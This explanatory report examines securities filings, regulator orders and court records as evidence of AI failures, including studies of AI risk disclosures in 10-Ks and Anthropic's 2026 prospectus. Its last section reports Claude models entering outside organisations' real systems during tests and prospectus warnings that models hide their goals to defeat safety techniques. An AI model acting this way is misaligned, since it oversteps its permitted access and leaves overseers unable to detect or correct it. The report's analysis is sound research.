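# Securities filings, enforcement actions and lawsuits as evidence of AI failures in use

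## The records and what each can prove

Securities filings and the documents from enforcement actions and lawsuits all have legal consequences. Listed companies report to their investors every year, regulators publish orders against firms they accuse of breaking rules, plaintiffs file complaints, and judges explain their decisions in writing. Some of these documents describe an AI failure, meaning that an AI system in real use produced a wrong, harmful or unintended result, whatever the cause.

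A company writes its annual report for people deciding whether to buy its shares, and a plaintiff's lawyer writes a complaint to win a case. Hardly anyone writes securities filings, enforcement documents or court papers to record AI failures. They are useful for studying those failures mainly because the writer usually risks something by lying, unlike someone who posts anonymously about a misbehaving chatbot. How much a document proves depends on who wrote it, what that person stood to lose, and whether anyone with authority tested the claims. The rules below are U.S. rules.

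### What companies file

The 10-K is the annual report that most US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. The company writes it, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must each certify that it is accurate and complete. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. The SEC's guide for investors, *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, warns that the agency does not vouch for the accuracy of any 10-K. The SEC sets the topics that a 10-K must cover, and by law its staff must review each company's financial statements at least once every three years. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) points out that a false or incomplete filing can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges.

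The most relevant parts of the 10-K are Item 1A and Item 3. Item 1A contains the risk factors, which warn investors of things that could hurt the company. A warning that an AI system could make mistakes leaves open whether it already has, a problem lawyers call hypothetical disclosure. Item 3 describes the company's significant pending lawsuits, including the facts that the other side alleges. An annual report can therefore contain a detailed account of an AI failure without the company accepting that any of it is true.

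Before a company first sells shares to the public, it files an S-1, a registration document that contains the prospectus for would-be buyers. The S-1 must also include risk factors, according to the law firm Cooley's *Risk Factors*. This may be the first time the company has had to write a long account of its own weaknesses under legal penalty. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company over a materially false registration statement without proving that anyone meant to deceive them.

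Companies announce some events between annual reports in an 8-K, or current report, in most cases within four business days of the event. The SEC's *How to Read an 8-K* lists triggers that include a large write-down (a recorded cut in an asset's value) and the discovery that investors should no longer rely on published accounts because they contain an error. After discovering such an error, the company generally issues a restatement, meaning corrected accounts, though sometimes much later. The ban on materially false statements covers these documents too. An AI failure triggers an 8-K for either of these reasons only if it destroyed enough value or caused an error in the accounts. Under Item 8.01, a company can also choose to report anything else it considers important.

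### Material to whom?

Most of these duties depend on whether information is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in making an investment decision. The severity of any harm to people is not part of the test.

An invented case shows how much the two can differ. A listed pharmacy chain uses an AI system to read doctors' prescriptions and print the labels. After a software update, the system sometimes turns "once a week" into "once a day". A patient takes seven times the intended dose and dies, and the family sues for $20 million. The chain has $10 billion in current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within about a year).

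The chain probably does not have to list the lawsuit under legal proceedings. Item 103 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules on what filings must contain, lets a company leave out a claim for damages of no more than 10% of its current assets, which for this chain is $1 billion. (The accounting firm Deloitte reproduces the text in *Subpart 229.100*.) The company must add together cases that raise largely the same issues, but it would take more than fifty claims of this size to exceed the limit. It may also leave out negligence claims of a kind that its business ordinarily attracts, and people do sue pharmacies over wrong labels. Neither exception depends on how serious the harm was, even when it was a death. The chain's lawyers might, however, have to argue about whether a label misread by software "departs from the normal kind" of claim.

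Lawmakers and regulators can choose a different test. Under Item 104 of the same rulebook, a company that operates mines must report every death at a mine during the year, unless the mine safety regulator has judged it unrelated to mining. It must also report the number of its serious safety violations, however little they cost. For environmental cases that a government brings, the reporting threshold is a possible fine of $300,000, or another figure of up to $1 million that the company chooses and discloses. Cybersecurity also has its own item. AI has none, so an AI failure appears in a filing only if it meets the general test.

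The general disclosure duties may also shrink. In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending the lighter rules now reserved for smaller and newer companies to an estimated 81% of reporting companies, according to *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

### What regulators and courts produce

A regulator that believes a company has broken the law can sue it in court or bring a case through its own administrative process. An administrative case ends in an order, which the regulator writes and publishes. The order states what the regulator believes happened and what the company must do or pay. Often its text is a settlement between the regulator and the company, though most people would take it for an official finding of fact.

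The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), a rule change made in May 2026, describes how settlements work. The agency brings a case only after an investigation has found signs of a violation, so there is normally evidence behind it. If the company prefers to settle, it signs an offer containing the terms, and the agency puts them into an order. By settling, the agency "forecloses its ability to obtain findings of fact and conclusions of law." It usually does not ask the company to admit anything. The agency risks little by overstating its case in a settled order, except that the company may refuse to sign and make it prove the case.

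Until that rule change, a settling company also had to promise not to deny the allegations in public. The SEC had required this since 1972. It has now dropped the requirement and will not enforce existing promises. A company that settled in 2023, for example, was bound by such a promise, so its silence is almost no evidence of whether the order was right. Even under the old policy, though, the company could contest the same facts in a lawsuit with another party.

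A private lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyer sets out what the plaintiff claims happened. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer who signs it vouches that the factual claims have evidence behind them or, where the complaint specifically flags them, will likely have it after further investigation. A judge can penalise a lawyer who breaks the rule. The standard has to be fairly low because the plaintiff usually cannot yet see inside the defendant's systems.

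Discovery is the stage before trial at which each side can require the other to provide documents, data and testimony. The emails, test logs and bug reports it brings out are the most candid of these records because employees wrote them for each other, not for a court. A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the case commits perjury, and a judge can punish a party that hides or destroys evidence. But discovery material mostly stays between the parties unless one of them files it with the court or uses it at trial.

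An opinion is a judge's written decision with reasons, addressed to the parties and to later courts. A higher court can correct it on appeal. How much it proves depends on the stage of the case. Early on, a defendant will often ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. An opinion from this stage can run to forty pages about how a chatbot harmed someone without establishing that it did. After a trial, the judge or jury decides what happened.

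Most disputes end in a settlement, a contract that closes the case, commonly with no admission of liability and often with confidential terms. A large payment suggests that the defendant was worried, but the payment alone does not show whether the worry was the evidence, the legal bills or the publicity.

### Allegation, admission, assertion, finding

Each statement needs its own label for evidential status, because one document can contain several kinds of statement. An allegation is what one side claims. An admission is what a company concedes about itself. A regulator's assertion is what an agency states after investigating, often in a settled order. A finding is what a court or jury decides after weighing evidence from both sides. In a civil case, that normally means it judged the claim more likely true than not.

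In the pharmacy chain case, the dead patient's family allege in their complaint that the AI system printed the wrong dose, that it printed wrong doses for hundreds of other people, and that executives knew.

A health insurer then reads about the lawsuit and cancels a large contract with the chain. The failure now matters to investors, so the company writes in its next 10-K that an update to its labelling software produced wrong dosing intervals on 312 prescriptions, and that it has switched the software off. This is an admission against the company's own interest, certified by two executives who risk penalties for false certification. It is good evidence that the software failed at least 312 times, but weaker evidence that there were no other failures, because the company decided how hard to look. If the company had written only that its automated systems "could" produce errors, it would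 not have admitted that any had occurred.

The SEC gets involved because the chain had told investors that a pharmacist checked every label. In a settled order, the agency states that executives knew by March that the checks had stopped. The company pays a penalty without admitting or denying this finding, so the March date remains the SEC's assertion.

Two years later the family's case reaches a jury, which finds that the wrong label caused the death. This finding is the strongest of the four, but it covers only one patient. The figure of 312 still rests on the company's admission, and the claim about March still rests on the SEC's order. The summary "court confirms that executives knew AI mislabelled 312 prescriptions" would be wrong on two points, because the jury decided neither the number of errors nor what executives knew.

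The ranking is rough. A specific admission that harms whoever makes it can be stronger evidence than an untested assertion, and an allegation that quotes the company's own emails can be stronger than either.

### How a failure reaches the public record

The invented case left an unusually full trail. To leave any legal record at all, a failure has to get through four steps.

1. Someone notices it. The patient was already ill, and the family might have blamed the illness.
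2. Someone traces it to the AI system. A wrong label looks the same whether a person or a program produced it. Editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue of reported AI harms, meet this problem often. Reports of crashes involving the same self-driving models frequently contain no technical detail that would separate one cause from another, according to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.
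3. Someone has a legal or financial reason to write it down. The family had one, and so did the company once it lost the contract.
4. The document becomes public. A 10-K does so through EDGAR, the SEC's online archive. An internal log may never do so.

The people who understand an AI failure best have a reason not to describe it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026), founder of the AI Incident Database (AIID), argues that a company that keeps a written record of AI harms may be preparing evidence for the people who sue it. Many companies instead collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, and avoid the words "harm" and "incident". If McGregor is right, searching discovery material for "AI incident" will miss much of the relevant evidence.

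Incident databases avoid the third step by relying mainly on journalists, who need no legal reason to write, but their methods are quite different. At the AIID, members of the public submit reports, and human editors decide what counts as an incident and group reports of the same event. The collection held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 reports, when Paeth and colleagues described it in 2025. The editors define an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. This definition includes unproven accusations and near misses, such as a self-driving car running a red light without hitting anyone.

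The AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly rich countries, compiles its catalogue automatically. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) describes how a commercial service called Event Registry scans news from around the world, groups the stories into incidents and classifies the harms. Each incident takes its headline and summary from the outlet with the most web traffic. Ledford, who searched both catalogues for harms to workers, warns that relying on news may overrepresent some industries, such as entertainment, and that each entry depends on how reporters framed the event.

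A news story can summarize a complaint. A database entry based on that story then repeats the allegation in the court file, so counting the two as separate sources would make the allegation look better supported than it is.

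## What companies say about AI in their annual risk disclosures

Thousands of US listed companies now warn investors about AI in the risk factors of their 10-Ks. The share of companies doing so rose from 4% in reports for 2020 to 43% in reports for 2024. The evidence is imperfect, but it mostly suggests that lawyers were adding a standard paragraph, not that companies were describing things that had gone wrong.

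### Counting mentions

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University made the widest count of AI mentions in 10-Ks. They searched more than 30,000 reports from over 7,000 companies, covering the reporting years 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake". They found over 110,000 matches in 50,700 different sentences. To check the search, they read 385 matches picked at random, and two had nothing to do with AI. From this they estimate that at least 98.78% of the matches do refer to AI.

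That check catches false alarms but not filings that the search missed. The keyword list does not include "algorithm", "self-driving" or "driver assistance", so the search would miss a company that blamed a loss on "our pricing algorithm" unless it also used a listed term. The researchers accept that their figures are probably a little low for this reason.

Most of the rise came after 2022. The share of companies mentioning AI in their risk factors grew sevenfold between the reports for 2022 and those for 2024. Over the whole five years, the share mentioning AI in the Business section, where a company describes what it does, only doubled, from 12% to nearly 25%. In the reports for 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the Business section, while only 7% mentioned it in the Business section but not in their risk factors. Some of that 26% probably had reason to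 worry, since a company can use AI to sort invoices or screen job applicants without considering it part of its business. Still, this pattern would be odd if the warnings came mainly from experience with AI.

### Why the percentages differ

Other counts are much higher. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, a press release from the business research group The Conference Board, reports that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 (an index of large US listed companies) disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023.

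This figure differs from the 43% mainly because the two counts cover different companies. The Maastricht count includes small banks, private credit funds and drug developers, while the S&P 500 contains only large companies, which tend to write longer risk sections and have more uses for AI. Both counts cover almost the same round of annual reports. The Maastricht researchers label a report by the year it covers, and most companies filed their 2024 reports in early 2025. The Conference Board used reports available by 15 August 2025.

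The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) puts the share at 83% as of December 2025. Most large companies file early in the year, so late filers probably explain only part of the increase from 72%.

The figures also depend on what counts as a mention. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reported that the software firm Metal found mentions of AI anywhere in the 10-K for 85% of Fortune 500 companies. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation*, which analyzes reports from 2019 to 2024, counts a single AI-related term as disclosure. By that rule, a bank that says it uses machine learning to catch fraud has made an AI disclosure.

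*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test, counting a passage only if it named one of 24 listed kinds of harm, such as discrimination or false information. A warning that rivals might adopt AI faster would not qualify. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified the passages, and its answers closely matched those of a person who labelled 100 of them without seeing the model's answers. By this test, 13% of companies disclosed at least one AI harm at the end of 2022, 46% at the end of 2024, and 57% in the third quarter of 2026.

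The last figure is the only one here that covers reports filed in 2026. It comes from an unusual set of 328 companies, which the researchers chose because each had provided or deployed an AI system involved in at least one publicly recorded incident. Even in this group, about two in five named no AI harm.

| Who counted | Companies | What counts as a mention | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All 10-K filers, about 7,000 a year | An AI keyword in the risk factors | 43% (reports for 2024) |
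| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | AI disclosed as a risk | 83% (December 2025) |
| Metal, in CIO Dive | Fortune 500 | AI mentioned anywhere in the 10-K | 85% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Companies with a recorded AI incident | A passage naming a kind of AI harm | 57% (third quarter of 2026) |

### What the warnings are about

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the sentences about AI in the 2024 risk factors of 50 companies, because a keyword count cannot show what a company was worried about. They chose the ten largest listed US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without describing it as part of their business. After removing headings and empty phrases, they had 444 sentences.

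Two of the researchers independently labelled each sentence as a legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk, and a sentence could have several labels. They agreed 90% of the time on legal risks (kappa 0.80), 82% on competitive ones (0.60), 95.5% on reputational ones (0.75) and 93% on societal ones (0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. By that measure, the competitive label is the least reliable and the societal label, which matters most for AI failures, is the most reliable.

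Companies mainly warned about legal and competitive risks, including the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, copyright claims, and falling behind rivals. None of these is a failure of an AI system. The societal category does include such failures, but it also covers criminals who use AI against the company. Of the 40 companies outside the technology group, 23 warned about cyberattacks and similar misuse, and 15 warned that AI systems might lack capability or be unreliable. The 72% figure for the S&P 500 is similarly broad. The Conference Board counted only 42 companies that cited a risk to their reputation from mistakes by consumer-facing AI, such as inappropriate responses.

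The Maastricht researchers found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, workers losing their jobs to AI, environmental damage, harmful interactions between AI systems, or AI-generated material polluting the information people rely on.

Whether a subject is missing depends partly on how much a company must write about it before researchers count it. Alphabet, Google's parent and one of the ten technology companies, wrote in its February 2025 10-K that its AI tools "may negatively affect human rights, privacy, employment, or other social concerns". Allmendinger and colleagues coded the single word "employment" as disclosure of a harm to workers. The Maastricht team evidently required more. Its finding supports the conclusion that the 50 companies did not discuss job losses, though some may have alluded to them. The two teams agree on polluted information, which no more than 2% of the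 companies that Allmendinger's team followed disclosed in any quarter.

The Maastricht team also noticed that the largest technology companies tended to attribute problems to faulty outside data or to customers who misuse a model. Meta, for example, wrote that it may have no insight into or control over what third parties do with its AI. This is partly true, because Meta has released models that anyone can download and run. The researchers give no count of such sentences, so the pattern is an impression from close reading. Still, the plainest admission of a technical limit that they quote came from an investment fund, Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, which wrote that neither its manager nor the businesses it owns can fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs.

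### When "could" means "already has"

In nearly all of these sentences, companies say that something "may" or "could" happen. If the event has already happened, such a warning can mislead even though it is literally true. US courts have dealt with hypothetical disclosure mainly in cases about leaked data, and the two best-known cases involve companies that now sell AI.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers. Alphabet had already warned investors in its risk factors that this could happen. In its next two quarterly reports (10-Qs, shorter versions of the 10-K), it told them that those risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued after the press revealed the bug that October. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let their claims about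 the quarterly reports go ahead. It reasoned that a warning about purely future risks can mislead investors if some of those risks have already come about. In 2024 Alphabet agreed to settle for $350 million and denied wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether the reports had misled anyone.

In its 10-K for 2016, Facebook warned that third parties could misuse its users' data. Shareholders allege that the company already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook argued that it had no duty to mention a past event that posed no known threat to the business. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed the claim to proceed, reasoning that the warning could mislead even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard argument, but dismissed the appeal in November 2024 without ruling on it. The Ninth Circuit's decision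 stands, and the case returned to the lower court.

Other appeals courts take a narrower view, as Allmendinger and colleagues note. In a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit thought investors were unlikely to read a warning about the future as a statement about the present. The legal risk of writing "could" therefore depends partly on where shareholders sue. The SEC has also brought cases against companies for describing events that had already happened as mere possibilities. It settled with Altaba (formerly Yahoo) for $35 million in 2018, Facebook for $100 million in 2019, and the publisher Pearson in 2021.

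In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that private investors cannot sue over a pure omission under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements. They can sue only if the omission made a statement misleading. The SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements, but a company whose chatbot has harmed someone may face less risk from shareholders if it never mentions chatbots in its reports than if it writes that they "could" cause harm. A lawyer who wants to mention the risk can write that errors "have occurred and may occur again". That wording addresses much of the legal problem but gives researchers almost no information about the errors.

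### Experience or caution

Companies' new warnings about AI seldom come soon after a recorded failure of their own, which suggests that companies are mostly not writing from experience. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a particular kind of AI harm. Only 6% came within a year after a recorded incident of the same kind at that company. Companies tended to add the warnings at about the same time. Of the new disclosures, 94% came in 2023 or later, and 27% came in the first quarter of 2024 alone, when most companies were reporting on the first full year since ChatGPT's release.

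The 6% underestimates how often experience mattered, because the researchers took their incidents from public databases that depend heavily on the press. If a bank's lending model misjudged applicants for a month and the bank quietly fixed it, there would be no incident to match. Some of the other 94% may well have followed such failures. But private failures in so many different businesses would be unlikely to cluster in one reporting season.

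In August 2018 Microsoft warned about five kinds of AI harm, in a passage that included the sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed." At the end of 2022, no more than 5% of the companies disclosed any given one of the five. Then all five warnings became common at about the same time. This timing does not fit the simplest account of copying, in which other companies followed Microsoft and the warnings spread over the few years after 2018.

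Shared alarm after ChatGPT's release explains this better, and lawyers probably copied from each other once the disclosures had started. *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (The National Law Review, 2025) describes the drafting of risk factors as "inherently defensive". SEC officials added pressure by warning companies about AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about AI, and asking for more specific accounts of AI risk. The data cannot separate copying from a common reaction, because incidents elsewhere were so frequent that one preceded 98% of the new disclosures.

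Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 listed companies, then looked for each incident in the company's 8-Ks, 10-Qs and 10-Ks from the following 12 months.

- For 4 incidents, the company described the event itself.
- For 3 more, it reported a resulting lawsuit or investigation without identifying the event as an AI incident.
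- For 278, it wrote only in general terms about the same type of technology or the same type of harm. In just 84 of these cases did the language match both.
- For 22, the search found nothing related.

To check the search, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 incidents from the last two groups and found no specific disclosure that it had missed. They also found no sign that specific disclosure had become more common over the years, even though general warnings had multiplied. With only seven cases, they could easily have missed a modest increase.

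Without specific disclosure, these companies' general warnings are a poor guide to what has happened. The companies did not necessarily hide something they had to report, because Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, and a chatbot's bad answer will rarely matter to a reasonable investor in companies of that size.

Tesla is the main exception. In its February 2021 10-K, it wrote that its vehicles "have been involved" in accidents causing death or injury and that it expected more. Allmendinger and colleagues checked a sample of incidents for which the company had disclosed the type of harm both before and after the event. They found a warning about the same kind of system or use for only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents. Across the whole sample, 46 incidents had such a warning, and 26 of those were Tesla's. Car crashes lead to lawsuits and recalls, so Tesla has a financial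 reason to be specific. For most other companies, the rise in AI warnings is weak evidence of whether their systems have failed more often.

Much the same thing happened earlier with cybersecurity. Companies that warned about cyber risks were at first more likely to suffer a breach later, so the warnings were somewhat informative. In 2011 the SEC published guidance on the subject, and companies began to include warnings regardless of their exposure to cyber risks. The link between warnings and breaches then weakened, according to research by Li, No and Wang (2018) that Allmendinger's team summarises. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recount that in climate reporting, companies often said too little until regulators forced them to say more. They add that researchers still disagree about whether the longer cybersecurity disclosures that followed SEC guidance were any better.

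A researcher can probably learn more about a company from an AI warning it wrote in 2018 than from one it wrote in 2025. Once nearly every large company includes a paragraph on AI, the details, such as a named product, a number or a past event, are more informative than the paragraph's presence. For cybersecurity, the SEC went beyond risk factors in 2023 and required companies to report material incidents in an 8-K. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) uses that rule as a model for AI.

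### What a changed sentence can show

Companies usually write each year's risk factors by editing the previous text, so a changed word can reflect a deliberate decision. In its 10-K of 29 January 2026, Meta wrote that its AI initiatives and other new products "may introduce additional risks and vulnerabilities that are not fully mitigated". In its 10-Q of 30 April, it replaced "may introduce" with "have introduced".

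Between the two disclosures, starting on 17 April, hackers took over Instagram accounts by getting Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to new email addresses. Allmendinger and colleagues, who reproduce both passages, classed Meta's revision after the incident as unspecific, and that seems right. With the new verb, Meta stated as a fact that its new products, including AI, had created weaknesses it had not fully fixed. But it did not say which weaknesses it meant or whether anyone had exploited them, so the new verb is not clearly an admission of the Instagram takeovers.

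There are other possible explanations for the change. Meta, then called Facebook, was the defendant in the leading case on hypothetical warnings, so its lawyers have an unusually good reason to avoid "may". They also made other changes to the passage, including adding a sentence about how quickly AI now finds security flaws across the industry. Without internal drafts or emails, nobody outside Meta can tell why the verb changed, or whether the people drafting the report knew about the Instagram attacks.

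Unchanged wording can mislead just as easily. In November 2024, a graduate student asked Google's Gemini chatbot for homework help, and it told the student to die. In its next 10-K, Alphabet repeated its warning about "harmful content" word for word. It added only one item to that list of AI risks, "violation of rights of publicity", which concerns the use of people's names and likenesses. Anyone who compared that report with the previous one to find out what had gone wrong would have noticed the new item about publicity rights, not the existing warning that covered the incident.

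Alphabet's response was typical. Allmendinger's team looked at 845 incidents for which the company had disclosed the type of harm both before and after the event. In 45% of cases the company left the passage unchanged, and in 44% it made changes that added nothing about that risk. It added information about the risk in 8% of cases, named the technology, product or harm involved in 2.7%, and reported the incident itself in 1.2%. In seven further cases a company stopped disclosing the risk after an incident, but not in response to it. Four of these deletions followed the settlement of lawsuits, and the other three came when temporary arrangements for reviewing content during remote work ended.

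A changed sentence is more useful for narrowing down dates. Meta's lawyers chose the new verb between 29 January and 30 April 2026, so a researcher can search that period for court papers, security reports and news stories that describe an actual event.

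## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus as a record of incidents

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. An AI failure is more likely to appear in this filing than in a 10-K from Alphabet or Meta, because Anthropic sells little besides AI.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk factors fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts them at about 30% of its words. The passages that reporters quoted are mostly warnings. A few are admissions, but Anthropic had already published the most serious incidents weeks earlier.

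### Which version counts

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the SEC on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). It published the S-1 in October, amended it at least three times, and sold the shares in November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed", as preliminary prospectuses always do. The same notice appears on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, by which time the company had set a price range of $70 to $78 a share. Section 11, which lets buyers sue without proving deceit, applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took effect. A researcher relying on that legal pressure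 should therefore quote the last version and use the earlier ones to find out when a passage changed.

An early version of a prospectus may omit information because it isn't ready. The October S-1 lacked full third-quarter results, and some people accused Anthropic of hiding them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought 26 days was too short to prepare them to the standard of an S-1, and expected them in the next amendment. They appeared there on 2 November, with an operating loss of $567 million.

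Anthropic wrote the June draft before it had told the public about any of the test incidents described below, so comparing the draft with the prospectus could show which warnings came before those announcements and which came after. The SEC lets companies submit drafts confidentially only if they publish them at least 15 days before they start marketing the shares.

Section 11 also covers the banks that sell the shares. The cover of the amended filing lists 22 of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can escape liability by showing that it investigated reasonably, so the banks had a financial reason to check what Anthropic wrote.

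Forecasts carry more legal risk in a first prospectus than in a 10-K. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects many statements that listed companies make about the future if they come with meaningful warnings, but it excludes initial public offerings. Courts may still excuse a forecast in an offering if specific warnings accompanied it, which gives lawyers a reason to write many warnings and probably accounts for some of the 94 pages.

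### Warnings

The sentence that got the most attention begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI systems could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A line under the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) says that Anthropic says its products could pose such a risk. That overstates Anthropic's sentence, which is about advanced AI in general. Anthropic reports there that some people, including some of its own staff, are worried, but doesn't say whether it agrees with them.

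Anthropic also warned that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The causes it listed were misalignment (goals that differ from what people intended), badly specified objectives and self-preserving behaviour. Its models could also develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). The company doubted it could insure itself against a catastrophe, because the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity.

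The most informative of these warnings is about Anthropic's own use of Claude. Its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly perform its research, including its safety research. Anthropic wrote that if a model used inside the company were misaligned, it could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems "or into the training of future models". A flaw in one model could therefore weaken the research meant to catch flaws in the next, a risk specific enough for a safety researcher to look for. Anthropic wrote only that this "could" happen and did not imply that it has.

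Unlike the companies whose 10-Ks the Maastricht researchers read closely, Anthropic wrote about dangerous AI capabilities and workers losing their jobs to AI. Chakravorti also found passages on rogue agents and the concentration of power in the industry. These subjects reflect what Anthropic worries about, or at least what its lawyers think investors might later complain about, but they are poor evidence of what has gone wrong.

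### Admissions

Some sentences do describe things that have already happened. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A careful lawyer would choose almost exactly this wording to avoid misleading readers by presenting a past event as a hypothetical risk. A researcher can record from it that somebody or something has got round Anthropic's safeguards, but not who or what did it, when, or whether anyone was harmed.

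Anthropic also admits in the prospectus that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. This is an important hazard, but it is not an AI failure as this report uses the term, because the sentence does not mention anyone getting such help.

In a third admission that Nolan reports, Anthropic wrote that its models are getting better at defeating some safety techniques, for example by hiding their goals or what they are doing, and that its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline as a result". If it does, Anthropic will find a smaller share of the failures that occur, and a future filing that lists few incidents will be weaker evidence that few occurred.

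Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks using AI's capabilities". It didn't identify whose AI they used, so the sentence isn't clearly an admission that Claude was involved in any attack. Anthropic had been far more specific in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), where it reported that attackers had used its own coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, and that it believed the Chinese state was behind them.

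### A lawsuit without a failure

The most prominent legal dispute in the filing began with a disagreement over how the government could use Anthropic's models, not with an AI failure. Anthropic had refused to allow unrestricted lawful use, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic sued.

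According to Nolan, a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In the S-1, the company warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and that customers might delay or forgo buying its products.

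Both courts were deciding whether the government had acted lawfully, so anyone using the lawsuits in AI companies' filings to measure AI failures would be wrong to include this one.

### What was new

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic published accounts of four incidents in which Claude models got into outside organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, not ordinary customer use. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide the behaviour.

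The incidents were already public when the S-1 came out, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) presented them as something that the prospectus "discloses". ABC News had already reported on Anthropic's account of the first three. A researcher who took the filing as the first source would date the disclosure almost three months late and might enter the incidents in a dataset twice. Radar Digital also refers to four AI models, while Anthropic reported four incidents. The two counts almost certainly refer to the same events, but they are not interchangeable because one model can cause several incidents.

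The delay in training does seem to have been new. Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training, for a new frontier model by more than a month. It did so to strengthen its safeguards against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). That reason does not suggest that the test incidents caused the delay, although news reports put the two next to each other. In the tests, models reached into other organisations' systems, whereas theft of weights usually means an outsider getting in. Some of the same security work might help with both problems, but that is a guess.

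The delay was a precaution rather than an AI failure, but companies rarely publish such facts. Anthropic mentioned it while warning investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors. A safety measure had already set Anthropic back a month, so a warning that omitted this would have closely resembled the ones that got Alphabet and Facebook sued. The public may know about the delay only because of the law on describing risks as hypothetical after they have occurred.

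Anthropic had already published some of the S-1's information about its use of Claude. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said Claude was producing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The S-1's "large and growing share" is vaguer. Anthropic also estimated in the Risk Report that AI assistance had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

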